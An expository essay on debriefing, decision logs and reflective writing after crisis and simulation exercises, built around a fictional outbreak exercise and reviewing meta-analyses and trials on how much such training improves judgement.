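The inspector was lucky. He said on Friday that he did not trust swabs, and on Saturday the laboratory withdrew the swab result, but according to the log he had no particular reason to doubt this test and did nothing to check it. He may now claim some credit, and without the log the group might have remembered him as the one person who saw the mistake coming.

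Red Horizon's debrief was scheduled to last seven hours, but the exercise had seventy players and four teams. A smaller exercise might need half an hour for people to describe their reactions and step out of their roles, an hour to share the facts and another hour to examine two or three decisions. The organisers should also explain what they invented or simplified, because a player may otherwise return to work believing, for example, that regional bulletins always copy hospital notes.

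### What the facilitator says

Medical teachers have developed several methods for these conversations. PEARLS, short for Promoting Excellence and Reflective Learning in Simulation, gives the facilitator a script with four phases: reactions, description, analysis and summary. To discuss the bulletin, the facilitator might ask, "What were your thoughts when it arrived?" If the team still missed the point, she might add, "Next time you might want to ask what it was based on."

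Debriefing with good judgment uses a technique called advocacy with inquiry, in which the facilitator gives her own opinion before asking for the player's reasoning. She might say, "I saw your estimate go from 0.45 to 0.65, and nobody asked where the office got its information. That worried me, because it could have been repeating the interviews. How were you thinking about it?" The player doesn't have to guess what she thinks, and he can correct her if she has misunderstood him.

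That remark would be useful on Sunday but ruin the exercise on Friday, because it gives away the hidden fact. PEARLS-style open questions are therefore safer for the evening reviews, and the facilitator can save her opinions for the final session. The two methods also overlap. PEARLS lets the facilitator choose among several techniques during the analysis, and the instructors in the trial by Schober and colleagues used advocacy with inquiry only for points the student had not raised.

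Facilitators do not always follow the debriefing script. McNutt, Tews and Kleinheksel (2021), in *Student Performance During a Simulated Patient Encounter Has No Impact on Debriefer*, analysed recordings of 187 debriefs by 32 teachers at an American medical school. Each debrief lasted 15 minutes and followed a scenario in which one student treated an asthma attack. The table shows how often the teachers carried out some of the 13 recommended steps.

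| Step | Share of debriefs |
|---|---|
| Student describes emotions or first reaction | 97% |
| Teacher corrects something the student did not identify | 95% |
| Student explains thoughts or reasons during the case | 63% |
| Student summarises the case | 5% |

Teachers offered a correction more often than students explained their reasoning. Skipping the summary did little harm because the teacher had watched the whole case. It would do more harm in an exercise with asymmetric information, where each player has seen different events. McNutt and colleagues did not measure what the students learned, but they cite a randomised trial in children's resuscitation in which scripted debriefing improved learners' knowledge and team leaders' performance. An inexperienced facilitator should probably use a script.

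Facilitators who know the subject well are especially likely to lecture. Lecturing was the US Army's standard method of debriefing until the early 1970s. According to Knowledge Jump's *After Action Review (AAR)*, umpires watched the training, estimated the outcome and then lectured the participants, often based on their own opinions. An observer can check for lecturing by timing how long the facilitator talks.

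Players also become defensive and share less when they expect blame or punishment, so the facilitator should ask about a particular message at a particular time rather than about someone's ability. Nobody should use the session to appraise staff.

The most senior person can also end a discussion without meaning to. *After-Event Reviews* points out that people's willingness to accept a view depends partly on the authority of the person expressing it. *How organizations learn*, a study of post-flight reviews in an Israeli fighter squadron, found that the reviews were also a means of social comparison and social control. The facilitator can reduce this pressure by collecting written answers before the discussion, then asking the most junior player to speak first and the director last.

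### How much debriefs improve performance

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review (or Debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an average effect of *d* = 0.79. It compares this with an earlier meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), which found *d* = 0.67 across 46 samples and 2,136 participants, some of them whole teams. The two figures are not directly comparable because the newer analysis counted several kinds of training outcome and the earlier one counted only performance.

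An effect size of 0.67 means that the average participant who had a debrief did better than about 75 per cent of those who did not. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25 per cent improvement, and later writers have repeated the phrase, but it refers to a rise from the 50th to the 75th percentile, not a 25 per cent increase in scores.

| Samples in the 2013 analysis | Number of samples | *d* |
|---|---|---|
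| All | 46 | 0.67 |
| All except three outliers | 43 | 0.54 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 |
| With a facilitator, except the outliers | 31 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 |

The three outliers had effects between 2.83 and 4.71, which are implausibly large for a short conversation. All three came from debriefs with a facilitator, so excluding them removes part of the apparent advantage of having a facilitator. The figure for debriefs without a facilitator comes from only 53 participants. Keiser and Arthur found that self-led reviews worked best when they focused on the team, or when participants used an objective record such as a video. A team with a good log may therefore be able to run its own evening review, as long as someone neutral keeps the hidden facts safe.

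In the 2013 analysis, the average effect was 1.07 when people rated performance and 0.58 when researchers used objective measures. Raters who know which people had a debrief may score them generously, so 0.58 is the more cautious guide.

Even that figure may be too high for a multi-day exercise. In 29 of the 46 samples, researchers compared participants only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain could have come from practice. The average was slightly higher in the 17 samples with a separate comparison group, which is evidence against this explanation, but many of those studies did not assign people at random. ACU, an Australian university, rates the quality of the 2013 analysis as modest because the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

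The average debrief in the 2013 analysis lasted about 18 minutes, and participants typically had about three. Across the 17 samples that reported a length, longer debriefs did not have clearly larger effects. These results don't show what people gain from half a day of discussion after a three-day crisis exercise. Keiser and Arthur (2022), in *A meta-analysis of task and training characteristics that contribute to or attenuate*, examined features of the task as well as the training. These features matter here because a long exercise differs so much from a short drill.

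Randomised trials that compare practice with and without a debrief help clarify what the averages include. Janicas and Narchi (2019), in *Evaluation of nursing students' learning using realistic scenarios with and without debriefing*, divided 120 nursing students in São Paulo into two groups that practised vaccinating a child. Both groups began with an average of about 7.7 out of 10. Students averaged 9.21 after practice with a debrief and 8.44 after practice without one. After the groups swapped, those who had first practised without a debrief averaged 8.94, and the others averaged 9.37. Because the teacher was not allowed to step in during the practice without a debrief, the trial cannot separate the benefit of reflecting on a mistake from that of hearing the right answer.

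In *Effect of Computer Debriefing on Acquisition and Retention of Learning* (2020), Michelet, Barre and colleagues had 28 midwifery students resuscitate a newborn in a computer simulation. Half of them then saw a colour-coded list of what they had done well or badly, and rated their own teamwork and decision-making. In the next scenario, these students had a median score of 13.25 out of 16 for such non-technical skills, while the others had 9. Technical skills did not differ. Two months later, the medians were 10 and 7.75, a difference that was no longer statistically significant. With only 14 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a lasting benefit.

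### The follow-up

Few studies have tested people months after a debrief, and the results are not encouraging. In *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (2022), Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues trained 84 students in Chile to escape from a burning building in a computer simulation. After each of four practice sessions, half spent ten minutes on six questions about what they had intended, what had happened, what had helped, what had hindered, what they would aim for next and how they would achieve it. The others read literary passages. Students who had reviewed their performance were more confident that they understood it (*d* = 1.03 after the last session). But they did not improve significantly faster during training, and about 12 weeks later they neither remembered significantly more nor relearned the task significantly faster.

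Players' praise for a debrief is therefore weak evidence that it worked. The trial was large enough to have a good chance of finding a moderate effect, but the comparison students also answered questions about their performance, which may have led them to reflect. Muñoz and colleagues also describe a 2009 trial by Morgan and colleagues, in which qualified anaesthetists scored 3.5 per cent higher six to nine months after a debrief, while a comparison group's scores did not change.

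People may also forget the lessons because nobody asks them to remember. CBS News' *Learning in the Thick of It* describes a manufacturing executive who read the review of a failed project and realised that the team was rediscovering the same mistakes. Muñoz and colleagues suggest asking people to recall their lessons during the months after training. They did not test this, but it takes little effort to try.

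A follow-up can begin with players writing down from memory what they decided to change and why, then comparing this with the notes they made on Sunday. Each player also describes a recent decision at work in which the change helped, or would have helped. The facilitator then gives them a short new case with the same problem in a different setting, such as two newspapers that report the same rumour from one witness. She does not mention the connection to Easton. Players who learned to ask what a report is based on should notice the single witness, while those who learned only to distrust regional bulletins will probably treat the two reports as independent evidence.

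## Decision logs and reflective writing

Players write a decision log during the exercise, recording a decision, the evidence for it, the alternatives and how confident they are. They do reflective writing afterward, to examine how they reasoned and what they would change. The log preserves what they believed before anyone knew the outcome, so at the follow-up they can compare it with what they remember. Without a log, they would have to rely on memory alone when they try to draw lessons from those beliefs.

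### One entry in a log

On Friday, the Easton team's director closed the plant at 11.50. This is the entry he could have written five minutes earlier.

| Field | Entry, Friday 11.45 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Close the Easton plant before the noon lorries leave |
| Evidence and source | Most patients ate Easton's salad (doctor's interviews). A regional bulletin names Easton (basis unknown). Swabs are negative (laboratory, misses some contamination). Easton failed its last inspection (anonymous caller, unchecked) |
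| Alternatives | Let the lorries leave. Hold them and repeat the test, but the laboratory needs until tomorrow |
| Probability | 0.45 that Easton is the source. I would close at anything above 0.20, because wrongly staying open does about four times as much harm |
| What would change my mind | A positive test at another plant, or proof that the caller was wrong |
| Review time | Saturday 9.00, when the laboratory reports again |

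An entry like this takes a few minutes to write. The director has to give the source of each fact, and so has to write "anonymous caller, unchecked". If the inspector had read this before the decision, he could have said at once that Easton had passed, instead of in the evening review.

The fifth field should name something that could happen before the review time. "New evidence" is too vague, because the director can decide later that whatever arrives doesn't count. The review time makes the decision easier to reverse, since the team has already agreed to look at it again and nobody has to start by admitting a mistake.

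Players should log only decisions that other people will act on or that are hard to undo, perhaps five or six a day. If they have to log everything, they will fall behind and fill in the gaps from memory. Nobody should edit an old entry. Corrections go in as new entries with their own timestamps.

### Why memory cannot replace the log

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, gives reasons to doubt that players can remember what they thought on Friday, even if they feel sure they can. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students were given no ending, while the others read a last sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as true, whether or not it had happened.

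In one group of students, those who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8 per cent, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all the stories and endings, and in every one the reported outcome seemed more likely to those who had read it, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts seemed relevant. Students who believed that the British had won gave more importance to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses.

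Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher, and estimates were 8.7 points higher when students had to guess the answers of people who had not known the ending. A facilitator who asks players to set aside what they now know is therefore asking for something these students could not do. Fischhoff argues that this prevents learning, because people who don't notice that an event surprised them have no reason to change the ideas that failed to predict it.

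The most direct evidence for keeping a log comes from *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), which compared people's memories with their own written forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall those numbers. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent after two weeks and 84 per cent after three to six months, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened.

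The researchers also fitted lines to the typical remembered values. On these lines, a student who had given an event a 20 per cent chance would remember giving it about 61 per cent if she believed it had happened, and about 20 per cent if she believed it had not. The 61 per cent figure is rough, because few unlikely events came true.

People at work also have a motive to seem unsurprised. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence describes the Nixon experiment to analysts and adds that analysts rarely appear, or let themselves appear, very surprised by events they are following.

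Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues found hindsight bias in 2021 with 890 participants (*d* = 0.60), but attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. The size of the effect is uncertain and may depend on the story used and the people tested. A log is still worth keeping, because even someone with an unbiased memory can forget whether she gave a probability of 0.45 or 0.60.

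### Hydra

British police forces use a training system called Hydra. After a shared briefing, the players split into teams and go to separate rooms. Control staff release information in stages, and each team logs its decisions and reasons. The teams then meet to explain and compare what they did. Because they have all received the same information, their logs can show which report led them to different conclusions.

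According to Government Technology's *L.A. Police Department's Hydra System Promotes Training for Command-Level Officers*, control staff in Los Angeles can see and hear the teams in their rooms. The staff can therefore compare the reasons in a log with what people said before writing it. College of Policing courses that use this kind of training cover subjects from firearms command to vulnerable people in custody, and the college also trains Hydra facilitators. Canterbury Christ Church University, which runs a Hydra centre, lists health and military staff among the system's users.

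In *Critical incident management*, Crego, the system's developer, cites the disasters at the Bradford and Hillsborough football grounds as a reason for commanders to gain experience where mistakes harm nobody.

Crego and Harris write that the Metropolitan Police also aimed to make commanders more accountable for their decisions and to certify them as competent. Both aims could make commanders less honest in their logs. A commander who expects an assessor to read her entry may leave out the anonymous caller and overstate her confidence. Organisers who want to use logs for learning should therefore keep them out of any assessment. If the exercise has to certify people, organisers should say so before it begins.

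Certification shows that someone met a standard on the day, but it doesn't show that the exercise made her better. *Offence or Defence* examined a similar British exercise, in which 50 police, fire and ambulance commanders in 13 teams responded to the same simulated terrorist attack at a railway station. The study used time-stamped decision logs and questionnaires to examine whether team members were pursuing consistent goals. Its results help show how commanders behave in an exercise, but it did not test whether the exercise improved their decisions afterwards.

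### Prompts that produce a useful reflection

Reflective prompts work better when they focus on one logged decision and cover what the person did, why, how well that way of deciding would work in general, and what to do next time. "What did you learn?" is a poor prompt because people can answer it without looking at any particular decision. In the table, the director of public health answers five prompts about a logged decision in two ways after the exercise, when he knows that the bulletin repeated the doctor's interviews and that the laboratory has withdrawn the swab result.

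| Prompt | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you decide, and how sure were you? | I closed the plant because the evidence pointed to Easton. | I closed it at 11.50, on a probability of 0.45. The swabs pointed the other way. |
| Which evidence moved you most, and should it have? | The bulletin confirmed what we suspected. | The bulletin took me from 0.55 to 0.75. It only repeated the interviews, so it should not have moved me at all. |
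| What could you have found out first? | Communication could have been better. | The inspector knew that Easton had passed. I never mentioned the caller, so he could not correct me. |
| Would you trust the same reasoning in ten similar cases? | Yes. The laboratory withdrew the swabs, so I was right. | No. Without the caller and the bulletin I would have been at about 0.16, below my own threshold. I did not know that the swabs were wrong. |
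| What will you do next time, and when? | I will question my assumptions. | When a tip has no name attached, I will read it to the team before I use it. |

The useful answers contain times, numbers and names that a reader can check against the log, while the weak ones would fit almost any decision in any exercise. The useful answers are also less flattering to the writer. The director, for example, has to explain why he should not have made his decision on the evidence he had, even though it turned out well.

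Players should write their first answers alone, before the group discusses the decision. After the debrief, they can add what they have learned but should leave the first version unchanged.

### Evidence from trainees who wrote at the end of the day

Management writers who recommend reflection often cite a field experiment by Di Stefano, Gino, Pisano and Staats. Company trainees spent the end of each working day writing about what they had learned, and a comparison group did not. Writers commonly quote the result as a 23 per cent improvement in test scores. Comparing that percentage with the effect sizes for debriefs requires knowing how widely the scores varied.

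*Learning by Thinking* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2014) has changed a great deal since it first appeared. A version titled *Making Experience Count* (Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues, 2016) combined the field experiment with two laboratory experiments and attributed the benefit of reflection partly to a better understanding of the task and partly to greater confidence. The 2023 version reports ten experimental studies with 4,340 participants. Given the choice, most people preferred more practice to reflection, which the researchers argue is often a mistake. In these studies, reflection helped most at the start of learning, provided that people already had enough experience to reflect on, and it could also help with related tasks.

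The SSRN repository still listed the paper as a working paper in July 2026, twelve years after it was first posted. Ten studies make a fluke less likely, but all ten come from the same team, so they do not replace replication by other researchers.

Readers also have to consider findings about other work by Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the reflection paper. Harvard received allegations in 2021 that she had fabricated data, found that she had committed research misconduct, and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations. Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, reports that a federal judge dismissed all eight claims in her lawsuit against the university in November 2026. The judge stressed he had not decided whether she committed misconduct. Later that month, Gino asked him to reconsider his ruling on one claim, according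 to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*. The papers at issue in the case came out in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The reflection paper, which exists only as a working paper, is not one of them.

Through a project called Many Co-Authors, Gino's 143 co-authors were all invited to say whether she had been involved in collecting the data for each study in their joint articles. The project posted their answers without vetting them. The reflection paper is not on the project's list of articles, so the project offers no information about its data. Gary Pisano, another of the paper's authors, has advised Gino during her legal case, so a check by someone outside the team would be more persuasive than his assurance.

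The paper has not been published in a journal, and there is no public account of who collected its data. These gaps would matter for any paper with such a striking result, though none of this shows that the reflection data are wrong. Organisers can treat the result as a reason to try reflective writing, but should not promise a 23 per cent improvement.

### Guided reflection in a planning game

*Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover far-sighted decision strategies* (Becker, Wirzberger and colleagues, 2023) provides better-documented evidence, with a plan registered in advance and published data. In the study's online game, players moved a spider across a web along a path of five points, each hiding a gain or a loss. Players could look at a point before moving, but each look cost $1 in the game. Values were small near the start and could be large at the far end, so a far-sighted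 player looked at the ends of the paths first.

Winnings depended heavily on luck, so the researchers inferred each player's strategy from their clicks and calculated what that strategy would earn on average over 100,000 simulated rounds. This expected score measures how well someone decided, with most of the luck removed.

The analysis covered 257 people, who each played 21 rounds. After every third round except the last, 128 of them gave written answers to nine questions about where they had clicked and why, how well their strategy was working, what tip they would give a beginner, and what they planned to do next. Another 65 wrote about subjects such as food or sports, and 64 played without writing. These two groups performed about equally well, so the researchers combined them.

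| Average over all rounds | Guided reflection | No reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score of the strategy used | 24.5 | 20.9 |
| Actual score | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| Rounds with no planning | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| Rounds with a far-sighted strategy | 60.3% | 54.2% |

The difference in expected score is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The best strategy would have scored 42.9. Nearly all of the extra improvement followed the first set of questions. Over the next three rounds, players who had reflected improved by 2.9 points a round, compared with 0.9 for the others. After that, both groups improved at the same pace. Players who started with poor strategies gained the most.

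The main limitation, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested one artificial task with questions written for it. Asking players how many clicks they planned to make may also have hinted that clicking matters, and many players had been making no clicks. They did not retest players weeks later, so the gain may have faded.

The experiment also does not settle Di Stefano and colleagues' claim that reflection is a better use of time than practice. People who reflected took about 30 minutes, and people who only played took under 13. In the time saved, the second group could have played nearly thirty more rounds and might have caught up. Extra practice is much harder to arrange in a multi-day exercise, where participants cannot replay a day but can spend ten minutes writing about it.

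### Length, timing and who reads it

Participants in Becker's experiment took about two minutes on average to answer each set of nine questions, so even a short reflection can be useful. Longer or slower answers were associated with greater improvement only among people who had been planning badly. In an exercise lasting several days, players could reasonably spend ten minutes each evening writing about one decision, then write a page within a few days of the end. The evening writing, like the evening review, gives them something to try the next day.

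The log and the reflection need different readers. Teammates and organisers have to see the log, since it helps the team during play and supplies the facts for the debrief. Participants can keep their reflections private and share only the changes they plan to make. People are more likely to admit that they ignored a colleague's warning if the colleague and their manager will not read about it. Organisers should also state in the invitation when they will delete each document. At work, investigators or a court may later ask for records of a decision, so people should keep the factual log separate from private notes about their mistakes.

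Grading reflections can easily do harm. The marker sees the prose and usually knows the outcome, so a fluent account of a successful decision tends to score well. Participants also soon learn to write the expected story, in which they make an error, have an insight and resolve to do better. The easiest remedy is to give credit for completing the reflection. If a course requires marks, the marker can check whether the writer quoted the log correctly, named a fact she could have obtained before deciding, and described a change that someone else could observe. The marker should give no credit for a good outcome or for admitting a bigger fault, and should not score the few probabilities in the log.

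Grades also give people a reason to have an AI system write the reflection. It can write the weak answers in the director's table with no knowledge of the exercise, and with a copy of the log it could probably write the useful ones too. Checking details against the log therefore won't show who did the thinking. Organisers can have people write by hand in the room, then ask each to explain one answer aloud for two minutes. An AI-written log is worse, because a summary generated in the evening may give tidy reasons that nobody had at 11.45.

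AI could be more useful for asking questions. Becker and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could guide people in reflecting on real decisions, though they did not test one. It could ask the director why he went from 0.55 to 0.75 and wait for his answer. The chatbot should not offer to improve players' wording, and players should not paste colleagues' names or confidential material into an outside service.

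## What controlled studies show about whole programmes

Written reflection helped the players in Becker's experiment plan better in the game they were already playing. But the organisers of a three-day exercise promise that people will weigh evidence better at work, months later, when nobody reminds them to. To test this, researchers first have to decide what to measure.

### What to measure, and how far learning travels

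On the last afternoon of the Easton exercise, the organisers could ask players whether they enjoyed it and feel more confident, or give them a written test on likelihood ratios. With more effort, they could run a second simulation about a different outbreak and count how often players ask what a report is based on. Or they could read the players' decision logs from their real jobs six months later. The logs would be the best evidence but are the hardest to get, so most studies use only one of the easier measures.

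Enjoyment and confidence are poor substitutes for other measures. In the Chilean trial of debriefs, for example, confidence rose without a clear gain in performance. In training for judgement, a rise in confidence can even be a bad sign, because people who were already overconfident become worse calibrated if they grow surer of their answers without getting more of them right.

Transfer means applying what was learned in training to a different task or to real work. In near transfer, the new task closely resembles the training, as when an Easton player deals with contaminated milk a week later. In far transfer, the subject, setting and time have all changed, and nothing reminds the person of the lesson. An example is the same player reading two analysts' reports on a company a year later and noticing that both rely on one press release. Improvement at work can also be near transfer. For example,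 a doctor who practises inserting a tube in a plastic model and then does the same in a patient is repeating almost the same task.

A good test of transfer should include a case where the obvious lesson of the exercise is wrong. Researchers could give former players two newspaper reports of a bridge collapse that use similar words but come from witnesses who never met. Players who learned to trace sources will find the second witness and become more confident that the bridge collapsed, while those who learned only that second reports are worthless will ignore the second report. If every pair of reports came from one source, both groups would get full marks.

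### Simulation compared with nothing, and with other teaching

Medicine has by far the most trials. *Technology-enhanced simulation for health professions education* (Cook and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies that compared simulation with no training, with 35,226 trainees in all. Its definition of simulation included virtual reality, mannequins, plastic models and human cadavers. *Comparative effectiveness of technology-enhanced simulation versus other instructional methods* (Cook, Brydges and colleagues, 2012) combined 92 studies that compared simulation with other kinds of teaching. The table gives the effect sizes, with the number of studies in brackets.

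| Outcome | Compared with no training | Compared with other teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 (118) | 0.30 (42) |
| Technique in a test setting | 1.09 (426) | 0.38 (51) |
| Behaviour when caring for patients, apart from speed | 0.81 (50) | 0.77 (11) |
| Effects on patients | 0.50 (32) | 0.36 (9) |

An effect of 1.20 means that the average trainee knows more than about 88 per cent of people who had no training, while an effect of 0.30 means that she knows more than about 62 per cent of people who learned the same subject another way. The two analyses cover different studies, so the difference between the effects does not measure exactly how much the other teaching achieved. Some of the difference may also come from weak study designs, since 405 of the 609 studies in the first analysis had no separate comparison group.

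The estimated effect on behaviour with patients is almost as large in the second analysis as in the first, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 1.66, which allows for slight harm as well as a very large benefit. The interval for effects on patients also includes zero. The strongest evidence that simulation improves results at work therefore comes from comparisons with no training. Five studies compared costs, and in these simulation was both more effective and more expensive.

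The pattern is similar outside medicine. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Instructional Effectiveness of Computer-Based Simulation Games* (Sitzmann, 2011) combined 65 studies of 6,476 trainees. In these computer games, people make decisions in an artificial environment and learn the consequences. Trainees who played them scored 11 per cent higher than other trainees on factual knowledge, 14 per cent higher on knowledge of how to do things and 9 per cent higher on later tests of what they remembered. Their belief in their own ability was 20 per cent higher, a larger difference than on any of the knowledge measures.

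These averages mix two kinds of comparison. In a summary for professional trainers, Sitzmann (2010) explained that some comparison groups did a laboratory experiment or an assignment instead of the game, while others got nothing extra. Trainees learned more from the substitute than players did from the game when the substitute actively engaged them. Sitzmann also found strong evidence of publication bias, meaning studies with disappointing results were less likely to be published, so the true averages are probably lower.

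She also found that trainees learned more when they could play as often as they liked, which is impossible with a single expensive weekend crisis exercise for seventy people, and that a game's entertainment value made no difference to learning. Costumes and decorated headquarters may help to recruit players, but these studies provide no evidence that they improve learning.

One large analysis, *Simulation-Based Learning in Higher Education* (Chernikova, Heitzmann and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict this picture. It combined 145 studies of complex skills such as diagnosis and problem solving, excluding studies that relied on people's ratings of themselves. The average effect was 0.85 on Hedges' *g*, which is almost the same as *d* but corrects for small samples. The effect was 1.02 compared with groups still waiting for training and 0.82 compared with groups that had other teaching,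 but this difference was not statistically significant.

However, only 16 studies used a waiting group, so the comparison is imprecise. The published standard errors imply that the effect could shrink by as much as 0.84, or grow by 0.44, when the comparison group gets some teaching. Chernikova and colleagues also put all other teaching in one category, so a lecture counted the same as supervised practice. Their result is compatible with Sitzmann's finding that active teaching is hard to outperform.

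The true effects also varied widely between studies, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one simulation in five would leave people worse off than the comparison group. The average of 0.85 is therefore a poor guide to how well any one exercise will work.

Newer results for other kinds of simulation differ again. Noyes (2021) combined 71 experiments on veterinary simulators, which let students practise on devices instead of animals, and found an average effect of 0.49.

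### Long exercises, role play and reflection

Chernikova and colleagues also compared simulations by length. Those lasting between an hour and a day had an average effect of 0.81, and those lasting from a day to a month averaged 0.80. This comparison provides no evidence that longer exercises teach more. It also doesn't show that extra days are useless, because the second figure comes from only 11 results and 459 people, and the longer simulations may have taught harder skills.

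An earlier meta-analysis, *Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013), compared simulations with one another. According to Chernikova and colleagues, it found effects above 0.60 for repeated practice and for practice spread over more than one day. This is encouraging for a programme that brings people back for several short cases, but less so for a three-day crisis exercise, in which players make one long attempt.

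Effects also varied by type of skill. They were largest for technical procedures (1.06) and smaller for managing critical situations (0.72), teamwork (0.50) and communication (0.44). The average effect was 0.63 for role play and only 0.31 for simulations in which people worked from documents. An exercise like Easton consists mostly of documents, conversation and roles, so a sensible guess would put its effect well below the overall average, even before allowing for the fact that 126 of the 145 studies came from medical education.

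Simulations with a planned period of reflection had an average effect of 0.78, and those without one had 0.80. This comparison is hard to interpret because almost all the studies gave participants some kind of feedback, which Chernikova and colleagues did not count separately. Many people in the "no reflection" studies may therefore have gone over their mistakes with an instructor.

Chernikova and colleagues conclude that reflection helps experienced people most, but their results are inconsistent. Among postgraduates and working professionals, simulations with reflection had a larger effect than those without it (1.10 against 0.86), while among less advanced students they had a smaller one (0.52 against 0.81). In studies where reflection was the only form of support, the pattern reversed, with an effect of 1.13 for the less advanced students and 0.69 for the more advanced group. These last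 two figures each come from only seven or eight results, so neither pattern is reliable. The findings give organisers no reason to drop reflective writing, but they don't show that experts need it.

### Games that reduce bias

These averages mostly concern tasks with a known right answer. Research on debiasing, or training people to avoid predictable errors of judgement, comes closer to the skills a crisis exercise tries to teach. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared computer games with instructional videos in two experiments, each with a single training session.

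The second experiment dealt with three errors: anchoring (staying too close to the first number one hears), assuming that other people think as one does, and judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. According to Medical Xpress (2016), the game reduced these errors by about 32 per cent immediately and 24 per cent in the long term, while the video reduced them by 25 and 19 per cent. The video therefore provided about four-fifths of the game's lasting benefit, and a video is easy to show to large numbers of people.

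The improvement extended to kinds of problem that the training had not covered. Cass Business School's *Video Games That Can Improve Your Decision Making in a Single Visit* makes the broader claim that players should be able to apply what they learned in any situation. That would be far transfer, which an experiment using short problems cannot establish, because taking part in an experiment may make people more careful than usual.

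Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing training transfers to improve decision making in the field*, tried to remove that clue. They gave 290 graduate students in three professional programmes a single training session against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits what one already believes. The students also solved a business case as part of a course, some before the training and others after it, and nobody told them the case was related to the training.

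In the case, each student led a motor-racing team and had to decide whether to race or withdraw. The case is modelled on the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Before that launch, engineers had looked for a link between cold weather and damaged seals, but they concentrated on flights with damage. The flights without damage, which had all taken place in warmer weather, would have made the danger much clearer. The case therefore tests whether people look for missing evidence, which the Easton director failed to do.

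Students who had already taken the training were less likely to choose to race. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website gives the reduction as 19 per cent, while the Association for Psychological Science's summary, *Debiasing Your Decisions*, gives it as 29 per cent. The lower figure is safer to quote. The summary also reports that the benefit was as strong among students who had trained at least 43 days earlier as among those who had trained 11 days earlier.

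The training may simply have made students cautious. Withdrawing was the right answer, so a student who had become afraid of every risk would have done well. The trained students were less confident in their choice, which fits this explanation. But they also wrote fewer arguments that merely supported racing, which suggests that they had weighed the evidence differently. A second case, in which the missing evidence showed that racing was safe, would separate the two explanations.

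A more serious weakness is that Sellier and colleagues relied on natural variation in the training schedule rather than random assignment to form the groups. If more careful students tended to come to the earlier sessions, they might have done better on the case without any training. The study also took place in a university course, where nobody would lose a job or die because of a bad decision. PsyPost reports that the researchers regard the study as a single field experiment that needs replication. Even so, it comes closer than most studies of simulation to testing whether people apply a lesson without being told to.

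### An hour of forecasting training

The best evidence for training people to state probabilities comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community from 2011. Its volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of real political and economic events and could revise them as news came in. Nobody knew the answers when the volunteers made their forecasts, so hindsight and generous marking could not improve the scores.

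In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some volunteers to a tutorial on probability and some to work in teams. The tutorial taught them, among other things, to start with how often similar events had happened and to average estimates when they had several. Both the tutorial and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. Grouping the best forecasters into elite teams improved accuracy further.

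Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) examined four years of these tournaments in *Developing Expert Political Judgment*. Volunteers who took the tutorial, which lasted less than an hour, had Brier scores 6 to 11 per cent better than those of the control group. Practice also improved scores, largely independently of the training. A 10 per cent improvement would lower a forecaster's score from 0.20 to 0.18. That gain is tiny for one decision, but over hundreds of forecasts it justifies an hour of training.

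The programme was a short course followed by repeated, scored practice. It had no invented story, no characters with secrets and no umpire, so it is not evidence for simulations. Its volunteers also had an easier job in some respects than a minister's adviser, because somebody else wrote the questions and each had a clear answer by a fixed date. The volunteers also did not have to act on their forecasts or tell a team to abandon a plan.

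An organiser can still put the tutorial on the first morning of a longer exercise, but if players then become better calibrated, the tutorial alone may account for the improvement. A study can isolate the effect of the exercise only if the comparison group also takes the tutorial.

### Crisis exercises and classroom role play

Studies of crisis exercises often don't test whether people improve. Perry (2022), in *The role of Crisis Management Simulation Exercises*, examined nine organisations whose crisis management teams, mostly senior managers, had gone through realistic full-scale exercises. She described each team's performance in detail and analysed what its members had learned. Among other things, they learned to keep thinking about long-term strategy during the emergency and to stay in close touch with the staff who handled communications. She also concluded that teams learned a little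 more with each exercise.

Such accounts can help a designer see where teams usually go wrong. But Perry had no comparison group, so she could not tell whether a team would have learned as much by discussing a competitor's disaster for a day. She had also worked for a crisis management consultancy, which she thanks for providing information. That gave her access to organisations that rarely let researchers in, but it makes an independent comparison more important.

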